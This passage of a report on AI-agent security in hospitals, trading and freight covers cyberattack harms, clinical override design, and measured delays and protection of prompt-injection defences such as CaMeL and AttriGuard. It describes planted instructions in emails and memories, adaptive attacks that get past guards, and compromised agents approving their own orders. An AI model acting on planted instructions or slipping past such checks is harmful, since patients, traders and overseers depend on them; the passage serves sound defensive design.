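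This design is much stronger than a before-and-after comparison, because attackers choose the date and hospitals can't prepare for it. But the study covers only Medicare patients, and it averages attacks that barely disrupted care with others that closed emergency departments to ambulances. In an earlier manuscript of the study, McGlave and colleagues found larger effects in the severe attacks but no rise in deaths within 30 days. So even without an attack, some of the patients who died in hospital might have died soon afterwards, or died at home after an earlier discharge.

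Neprash and colleagues report in their appendix that patients already in neighbouring hospitals did not die at a significantly higher rate. This doesn't contradict the San Diego results, which concern people who arrived by ambulance during the attack.

A short disruption seems to do less harm. The WannaCry attack of 2017 reached many hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), but security researchers halted it within a day. In *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) found about 6% fewer admissions at infected hospitals but, according to Dameff and colleagues, no difference in deaths.

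Switching off one compromised agent should harm patients far less than these attacks did, because ransomware can cut off access to records, scans and drug systems all at once. The harm would be closer to that of an attack if the agent had taken over work that staff could no longer do by hand. The same problem makes it hard for a supermarket to halt its ordering software.

### Synnovis: a blood test that came late

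On 3 June 2024, ransomware disabled the computers of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. NHS England told patients in *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack* that emergency services remained open as usual, but emergency departments need blood results to match a transfusion or find out why a patient is getting worse.

The two worst-affected hospital groups cancelled more than 10,000 appointments. In June 2025, one of them, King's College Hospital, confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result, according to BBC News' *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025). The *Health Service Journal* counted nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack, the BBC also reports. Patient care suffered in 170 of them, including one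 case of severe harm and 14 of moderate harm.

Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) describes the UK case as the first known in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack contributed to a patient's death. An earlier case in Germany shows why confirmation is difficult. In 2020, a woman died after a cyberattack on a Düsseldorf hospital forced her ambulance to go elsewhere, but prosecutors concluded that she was so ill that the delay had made no difference.

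An investigation like the one at King's can follow a single patient's care in detail, unlike a study of insurance claims, but it can't estimate how many other patients died because of delays that nobody investigated. The incident count can also miss cases, because staff have less time to report problems when their systems are down.

### When security itself is too slow

Security measures can delay care even when no attack is under way. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) compared US hospitals before and after data breaches. In the three years after a breach, the time patients with chest pain waited for an electrocardiogram rose by as much as 2.7 minutes, and the 30-day death rate after a heart attack rose by as much as 0.36 percentage points. The researchers suspected that new security measures, such as extra login steps, had slowed staff down, but they did not observe the measures directly,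 so this explanation is unproven.

Staff often work around such delays. *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015), by Koppel, Smith and colleagues, describes clinicians putting polystyrene cups over the sensors that log a computer out when its user walks away. The cups leave no record to review. Official overrides are safer because the system can record who used them and when.

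One emergency override is "break-glass" access, named after the glass on a fire alarm. It lets a clinician open a patient's record without the usual permission, typically after giving a reason, and logs the event for later review. A doctor may need it to check immediately for allergies in an unconscious patient they have never treated. US privacy rules require hospitals to have some procedure for accessing records in an emergency.

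Break-glass access can become too common to review. Røstad and Edsberg (2006) studied a month of access logs from hospitals in central Norway. Staff had used exceptional access to open 54% of the roughly 99,000 records viewed that month, and 43% of users had done so at least once. The logs contained about 295,000 such events. At one minute each, reviewing them all would take about 4,900 hours, or a month of full-time work for around 30 people. An intruder with a stolen account could easily go unnoticed among so many exceptions.

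Doctors also override most drug warnings, but many of these overrides are sensible. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians at outpatient clinics overrode 53% of about 157,000 warnings. The researchers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate. In intensive care, Wong and colleagues (2018) judged 82% of overrides appropriate, but harm or potential harm was about six times as common after the inappropriate ones. A high override rate therefore doesn't by itself show that staff are careless, because most of the warnings may be wrong.

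### The vecuronium death at Vanderbilt

Many hospitals keep drugs in computer-controlled cabinets. A nurse can normally take out only the drugs that a pharmacist has approved for that patient. An override unlocks other drugs immediately, so that the nurse doesn't have to wait for the pharmacist in an emergency.

In December 2017, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center was recovering from a brain bleed when a doctor ordered Versed, a sedative, because she was anxious about a scan. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, typed "VE" into the medication cabinet but could not find Versed, because the cabinet listed it by its generic name, midazolam. She used the override, typed "VE" again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. She missed several warnings, including one on the vial's cap, and nobody monitored the patient after the injection.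 The patient stopped breathing and died the next day. In 2022, a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult.

The scan was not an emergency. Vaught said that nurses used overrides every day, partly because of problems with a new records system, and that they had used at least 20 in three days while caring for this patient. A hospital medication-safety officer testified that the problems with the cabinets had ended weeks earlier. If Vaught's account is right, overrides had become so routine that using one no longer indicated anything unusual.

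The override's design made the mistake worse, because it skipped the pharmacist's approval and also widened the choice from one patient's drugs to a much longer list. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation, later recommended that cabinets require at least five letters in a search. Typing "VERSE" cannot bring up vecuronium, and the three extra letters take about a second.

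### Who may override an agent's block

An agent that prepares drug orders would need a similar override, because any check on its orders will sometimes block a good one. In the example at the start, one order in 10,000 was an attack, and the check caught 80% of attacks but wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate orders. Out of 10,000 orders, it would block about 100 legitimate ones and, on average, 0.8 malicious ones. Only about one block in 126 would be a real attack, so staff would learn from experience to override every block without reading it, and they would be right to do so more than 99% of the time.

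If the check wrongly blocked only 0.1% of legitimate orders, about one block in 14 would be correct. Reducing false blocks may therefore do more than any warning text to make staff take blocks seriously. An attacker could make staff take them less seriously by triggering many harmless blocks before sending the malicious order.

The hospital cases suggest four rules for the override itself.

| Question | Possible rule | Reason |
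|---|---|---|
| Who may use it? | A clinician treating the patient, under their own login | A compromised agent must not be able to approve its own order |
| What does it skip? | Only the check that caused the block | The Vanderbilt override also removed the limit on which drugs the nurse could choose |
| How long does it last? | One order for one patient, expiring after a few minutes | An attacker could use an override that stayed open |
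| Who reviews it? | A pharmacist the next day, with security staff if the order looks suspicious | Reviewers need few enough cases to read each one |

As with crypto transfers, the person approving a drug order should see the order itself, including the drug, dose and patient, rather than the agent's summary. Hard limits on dose should stay in place, with a separate procedure for the rare patient who needs more.

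The hospital also has to review the check itself. If staff override 95% of its blocks and the pharmacist agrees with nearly all of those decisions, the hospital should change the check. If one account suddenly uses the override far more than others, security staff should find out whether someone has stolen the account.

Requiring a second person's approval before each override would make misuse harder, but a colleague may not be free during a resuscitation. Notifying a second person at once, without waiting for an answer, gives some of the same protection. But for a drug that acts within seconds, a notification mainly helps catch the next bad order.

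### Why refusing is not a safe default

A trading agent that is unsure can usually stop placing orders, but a medical agent that stops acting may leave a patient without treatment. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an almost absolute block on ordering warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can dangerously increase its effect. Clinicians who met the block gave up the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% for those with the usual safeguards. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately.

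The right response to a block depends on how likely the order is to be malicious and what waiting would cost. Let q be the chance that a blocked order is malicious, M the harm if a malicious order goes ahead, and W the harm if a genuine one waits. Releasing the order does less expected harm when

q < W / (W + M)

Suppose M is 50 and W is 1, as they might be for a drug needed within a minute. The threshold is then about 2%, so an order with a one-in-126 chance of being malicious should go ahead. For an antibiotic that can safely wait ten minutes, W might be 0.01, which lowers the threshold to 0.02%, so an order with the same chance of being malicious should wait. These values are invented, and in practice a clinician who can see the patient has much better evidence about q than the average rate.

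A hospital can't leave this calculation until the emergency. It can decide in advance what should happen for each type of action when a check blocks it or takes too long:

- For an ambulance request, the system sends the ambulance and keeps checking, since a dispatcher can recall it.
- For a new drug order, the agent hands the decision to a clinician immediately, and the cabinet keeps a short list of emergency drugs available without the agent.
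- For a drug already running through a pump, the pump continues at its current rate and calls a nurse. Suddenly stopping a drug that supports blood pressure can kill a patient within minutes.

The last rule works only if the current rate is safe. If an attacker has already raised it, continuing would prolong the harm, so the pump also needs a maximum rate that the agent cannot change.

Straw and colleagues collected accounts from Reddit in which hospital staff describe failed door and paging systems keeping them from patients who needed urgent care. Nobody has verified these accounts, but a hospital that connects an agent to its doors or pagers should make sure staff can open the doors and call for help when the agent is off.

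## How much delay security checks add, and which deadlines they fit

A hospital needs fewer emergency overrides if its security checks finish before the patient needs the drug. Brokers, freight companies and robot operators also need checks that meet their deadlines. The fastest checks take microseconds, while the slowest that researchers timed in 2026 added more than two and a half minutes to a task. Much of the difference comes from how much text a language model has to write during the check.

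### How the main kinds of check work

A fixed rule compares an action with preset values. The pre-trade checks that Knight Capital lacked work this way and take microseconds. Rules can also search text for known attack phrases, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026), this search took a median of 2.1 milliseconds on a chatbot that answers customers from stored documents.

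The small classifier in the same test, a model trained to sort inputs into safe and unsafe, took 18 milliseconds. *Persona Guardrail*, which the ride-hailing company Uber uses on its customer-facing agents, gets similar speed from a much larger model by limiting its answer to one token (a word or part of a word) that means allow or block. A language model can read its input largely in parallel but writes one token at a time, so a one-token answer avoids most of the delay. About 93% of the text that Uber's guard reads is the same for every request, so the server processes it once and stores the result. Uber also tried models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic, but network and server delays stopped them from reliably answering within 100 milliseconds.

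Other guards write out their reasons before giving a verdict. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to review each tool call before the agent makes it. The model reads the user's request, the history and the proposed call, then writes about 200 tokens, which takes 0.6 seconds. The agents in the test made about four calls per task, so the guard added 2.5 seconds per task.

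A slower method runs part of the task again to find out what caused an action. Suppose a carrier's email tells a freight agent to send a pickup number to a new address. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites such text to weaken anything that works as a command, then has the agent's model generate its next step again. If the agent still proposes the same action, the user's request probably explains it. If the action disappears, the email probably caused it, and the guard blocks it. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar test each time a tool returns new text. When it finds an attack, it removes the planted instruction and lets the agent continue with the user's task.

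The last method keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. In CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from emails and web pages. Ordinary code runs the program, records where each value came from and checks whether the agent may use it as the program directs. An email can't add a step because the program is already written, but it can still supply a false price or address. The planner also can't revise the program if something unexpected happens. In He and colleagues' tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an agent with CaMeL completed 38% of harmless tasks, compared with 58% for an unprotected agent. A related design, IPIGuard, also plans its tool calls in advance but lets the agent make extra calls that only read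 data. It completed 74% but let some attacks through.

### Measured delays and protection

Most of these tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking and travel tasks that include text planted to redirect them. Each delay in the table is how much longer the system takes with the check than without it. Where a row gives two results, the first is for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the second for Llama 3.3 70B.

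| Check | Test and hardware | Added delay | Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns (Ahmed and colleagues) | Chatbot, one Nvidia A100 chip | 2.1 ms median, 4.3 ms P95 | Not measured alone |
| Small classifier (Ahmed and colleagues) | The same | 18.4 ms median, 27.6 ms P95 | 71% to 44%, with text patterns |
| One-token guard (*Persona Guardrail*) | One accelerator, 5 to 50 requests a second | 19 to 25 ms median, 77 to 104 ms P99 | Different measure, see below |
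| Second model (Zheng and colleagues) | AgentDojo, hardware not stated | 0.6 s per call, 2.5 s per task | 25% to 1% |
| Re-running (He and colleagues) | AgentDojo | 21 s and 27 s per task | 17% and 15% to 0% |
| Re-running (Zhang and colleagues) | AgentDojo, Qwen3-Max | 24 s per attacked task, 21 s per harmless one | 33% to 0% |
| IPIGuard | AgentDojo | 91 s and 37 s per task | 17% and 15% to 3% and 2% |
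| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 154 s and 91 s per task | 17% and 15% to 0% |

*Persona Guardrail* reports that the guard approved messages it should have blocked at a rate of 4.7%, compared with 25% for a language model given only a general description of the agent. The test covered users' requests and agents' replies, but not individual tool calls or instructions hidden in documents.

The times per task are hard to compare because the unprotected agents ran at very different speeds. An AgentDojo task took 11 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 26 seconds with Qwen3-Max. Zheng and colleagues' figures imply about 35 seconds for their agent, including the guard. Delays can also vary widely for the same model within one paper. *Persona Guardrail* gives a median of 95 milliseconds for its model in an early comparison, but 19 to 25 milliseconds in a later test of the serving system.

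The same defence can also do worse in someone else's test. AttriGuard stopped every attack in He and colleagues' main tests, but when Zhang and colleagues tested it, 1.5% to 7.3% of attacks succeeded, depending on the agent's model. It also blocked or changed the agent's work in 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. AgentSentry did so in 2% to 5%, but its inventors chose the comparison.

A defence can even appear to save time by preventing the agent from finishing its tasks. PIGuard, a classifier that checks for planted instructions, cut the average time with Gemini from 11.5 to 6.7 seconds. But the share of harmless tasks the agent completed also fell, from 58% to 35%, so some of the time saved probably came from unfinished tasks.

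Most of the attack success rates are for fixed attacks written without knowledge of the defence. In tests by He and colleagues, the success rate against PIGuard rose from 5% to 52% when attack software could learn from the guard's responses and try again. Against AttriGuard it reached 6.6%. No attacks succeeded against AgentSentry in 949 standard tests per model, but 11 of 96 succeeded in longer tasks, where the planted text could take effect many steps later.

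### How long people take to respond

Human approval is the slowest and least predictable check. Evidence from other kinds of alert gives a rough idea of the delay. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers who were already sitting at the controls took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over from an automated car when asked to do so in a non-emergency.

People take longer to respond to alarms when they have other work. Bonafide and colleagues (2017) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they took a median of 10.4 minutes to respond to patient monitor alarms. Nurses caring for only one patient took 3.5 minutes. Fewer than 1% of the alarms needed any action, so a slow response was often reasonable.

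Neither study measured how long people take to approve an agent's action. They suggest that an operator should plan for approval to take seconds only if someone is already watching that task, and minutes otherwise.

### Which checks fit which deadlines

The next table compares these delays with six latency budgets. The budget for a retail trade assumes a ten-second deadline and an agent that takes three seconds to decide. The vehicle's budget is one cycle of a fast controller, as in the robots described earlier. The other four are rough assumptions, and an operator would need to measure its own.

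| Check | High-frequency order (10 µs) | Retail trade (7 s) | Freight booking (10 min) | Vehicle control loop (5 ms) | Triage decision (2 min) | Resuscitation (5 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on a number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text patterns | No | Yes | Yes | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Classifier | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Second model, a few steps | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
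| Re-running | No | Usually not | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Isolation | No | No | Yes | No | Sometimes | No |
| Human approval | No | No | Usually | No | From the triage nurse | Only from someone at the bedside |

Whether re-running fits the deadline for a retail trade depends on the agent. An AgentDojo task usually takes several model calls, and re-running made the whole task take 1.9 to 2.9 times as long. If the same ratio held for an agent that makes one three-second call, that agent would finish in about six to nine seconds, just within the deadline.

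That still wouldn't protect it from false news, because re-running detects commands and false news contains none. Two attacks got past AgentSentry in a similar way, by presenting a false recipient as an ordinary fact. For retail trading, checking the news report's source would be more useful than a slower search for instructions.

A check that meets the deadline can still do harm by blocking good actions. Zheng and colleagues reviewed 307 cases that their guard had wrongly flagged as unsafe, and 44% involved a legitimate use of a sensitive tool. Trading agents routinely move money and hospital agents routinely order powerful drugs, so such errors could be common in both fields.

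### When the typical delay fits but the slowest cases do not

Suppose a warehouse robot has 100 milliseconds to check each new instruction and uses a guard with the same delays as the one in *Persona Guardrail*. At 50 requests a second, most checks would finish in time, since the median delay is at most about 25 milliseconds and P90 is at most 61. But P99 is 104 milliseconds, so more than one check in 100 would be late. A robot that makes ten checks a second would miss its deadline at least six times a minute.

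The designer has to decide what the robot does when the guard's verdict is late. If the robot acts without the verdict, an attacker can try to get past the guard by slowing the guard down. If the robot waits, it will stop needlessly several times a minute. A fixed safe action, such as continuing slowly on the old route, is better if one exists.

Long inputs are one cause of slow checks. Uber's guard rejects any input over a fixed length before processing it, which affects 2.1% of requests. This works for a customer who can send a shorter message, but a hospital couldn't reject the longest 2% of its patient records.

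Delays also build up over a task. If each check has a 1% chance of being late, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one late check in n steps is

P(late) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 20 steps, this is 18%. In practice, late checks tend to cluster because many agents need the guard at the same moment. If a news report triggers 1,000 requests at once to a server that can handle 75 a second, the last answer takes more than 13 seconds. Operators should therefore test the guard with the traffic they expect during a shock.

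It should also time the whole chain of checks, including the network. Ahmed and colleagues report a P95 of 97.4 milliseconds for all their checks together, which is exactly the sum of the P95 figures for the six parts. Adding them would be right only if all six parts were slow on the same requests. If they vary independently, the true figure is probably lower.

### Making a slow check fit

One option is to run the check while the agent keeps working, and hold only the final action until the verdict arrives. The added delay is then

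added delay = max(0, time for the check − time the agent still needs)

If a freight agent reads a suspicious email and then spends eight seconds comparing rates, a 2.5-second check of the email that runs during the comparison adds no delay, while a 20-second check adds 12 seconds. With a guard like StepGuard, which reviews each step, the agent might wait only for the last verdict, which takes 0.6 seconds instead of 2.5. But letting the agent continue before the verdicts arrive is safe only if the earlier steps can't do harm. An agent that sends a customer's details to an outside website as part of a search has already leaked them, even if the guard later blocks the booking.

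Operators can also check some inputs before the agent needs them. A broker can verify a carrier's phone number when the carrier registers, and a hospital can verify its drug limits before a patient arrives. Operators can't check breaking news before it arrives. Even when an input can be checked early, it may change after the check, or the agent may use it in a different situation. *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note in an agent's memory saying that routine cleanup means emptying a whole workspace. If a user later wants only temporary files removed, an agent that follows the note deletes project files too. The paper's system therefore checks each memory again when the agent retrieves it for a new task. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless memories, it caught 69% to 76% of the risky ones.

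Another option is to save slow checks for large or irreversible actions. If 2% of actions go through a 25-second check, the average delay across all actions is only half a second, but one action in 50 still waits the full 25 seconds. Some of those may be the most urgent. Giving a drug to restart a patient's heart, for example, is irreversible and must happen immediately. The size threshold should apply to the running total as well as to each action, as with a wallet's spending cap. Ordinary code should decide which actions need the slow check, since a compromised agent could describe a large transfer as routine.

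Sometimes the agent can act provisionally and finish the check afterwards. A broker can reserve a truck but withhold the pickup number, and a crypto wallet can use a time lock to delay a transfer so its owner can still cancel it. This works only if the first step can be undone with little harm. A shipper that cancels too many bookings will lose its carriers' trust, and an attacker could tie up trucks by triggering hundreds of bookings that later fail the check. Some actions, such as injecting a drug, can't be done provisionally.

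### Slowing the market down

Exchanges can change the deadline. IEX, a US stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a long coil of fibre. This gives the exchange time to update the prices of certain waiting orders before fast traders can take advantage of old ones. A trader who runs security checks before sending an order still arrives later than one who doesn't, because the delay is the same for everyone. The exchange could run its own checks during the delay, but 350 microseconds is about a fiftieth of the time that Ahmed and colleagues' small classifier needs.

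A batch auction gives traders more time. The exchange collects orders for a fixed interval and then trades them all at one price, instead of matching each order as it arrives, so arriving first within the interval brings no advantage. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed batch auctions, with intervals of perhaps a tenth of a second, to end the speed race between trading firms.

If orders are equally likely to arrive at any point in the interval, a check that takes d seconds makes an order miss its auction with probability

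P(miss) = d / length of the interval

as long as d is shorter than the interval. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, a 10-microsecond check causes one order in 10,000 to miss, while a 20-millisecond classifier causes one in five. Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions every five seconds until March 2020. At that pace, a 0.6-second check would delay only 12% of orders to the next auction.

An operator can't introduce batch auctions alone, and an exchange that introduces them may lose business to faster rivals. Auctions also don't correct false reports or bring in more buyers, so the price can still collapse if hundreds of deceived agents sell in the same auction.

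### Which control should come first

FARSIGHT, Wang and Saxena's rating scheme for trading agents, covers five abilities that also matter in other fields. Their order of importance depends on the deadline and on how easily someone can undo the harm. The choices below are judgments based on the delays and cases described so far, not FARSIGHT ratings.

| Field | Control to build first | Ability | Reason |
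|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | Limits on orders and positions | Limit losses | Nothing slower fits |
| Retail trading | A fast path that freezes new orders | React | Many agents may sell before anyone can check the news |
| Crypto transfers | Caps and time locks in the wallet | Limit losses | Nobody can reverse a completed transfer |
| Freight | An identity check before releasing the pickup number | Resist attackers | There are often hours between booking and pickup |
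| Stock ordering | A comparison of orders with separate sales records | Foresee | A bad order can look harmless for weeks |
| Vehicles and robots | Braking and speed limits outside the language model | React | Most models are too slow to prevent a collision |
| Emergency medicine | A way for clinicians to treat patients without the agent | Recover | Stopping the agent can itself delay treatment |

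In retail trading, the choice of defence depends on whether a broker or a customer is making it. In the simulated market, a freeze reduced the crash after a false report more than hard limits did, so a broker with thousands of agent accounts has good reason to build a freeze first. A single customer can't stop other people's agents from selling, so a cap on how much their own agent can lose would protect them more reliably.
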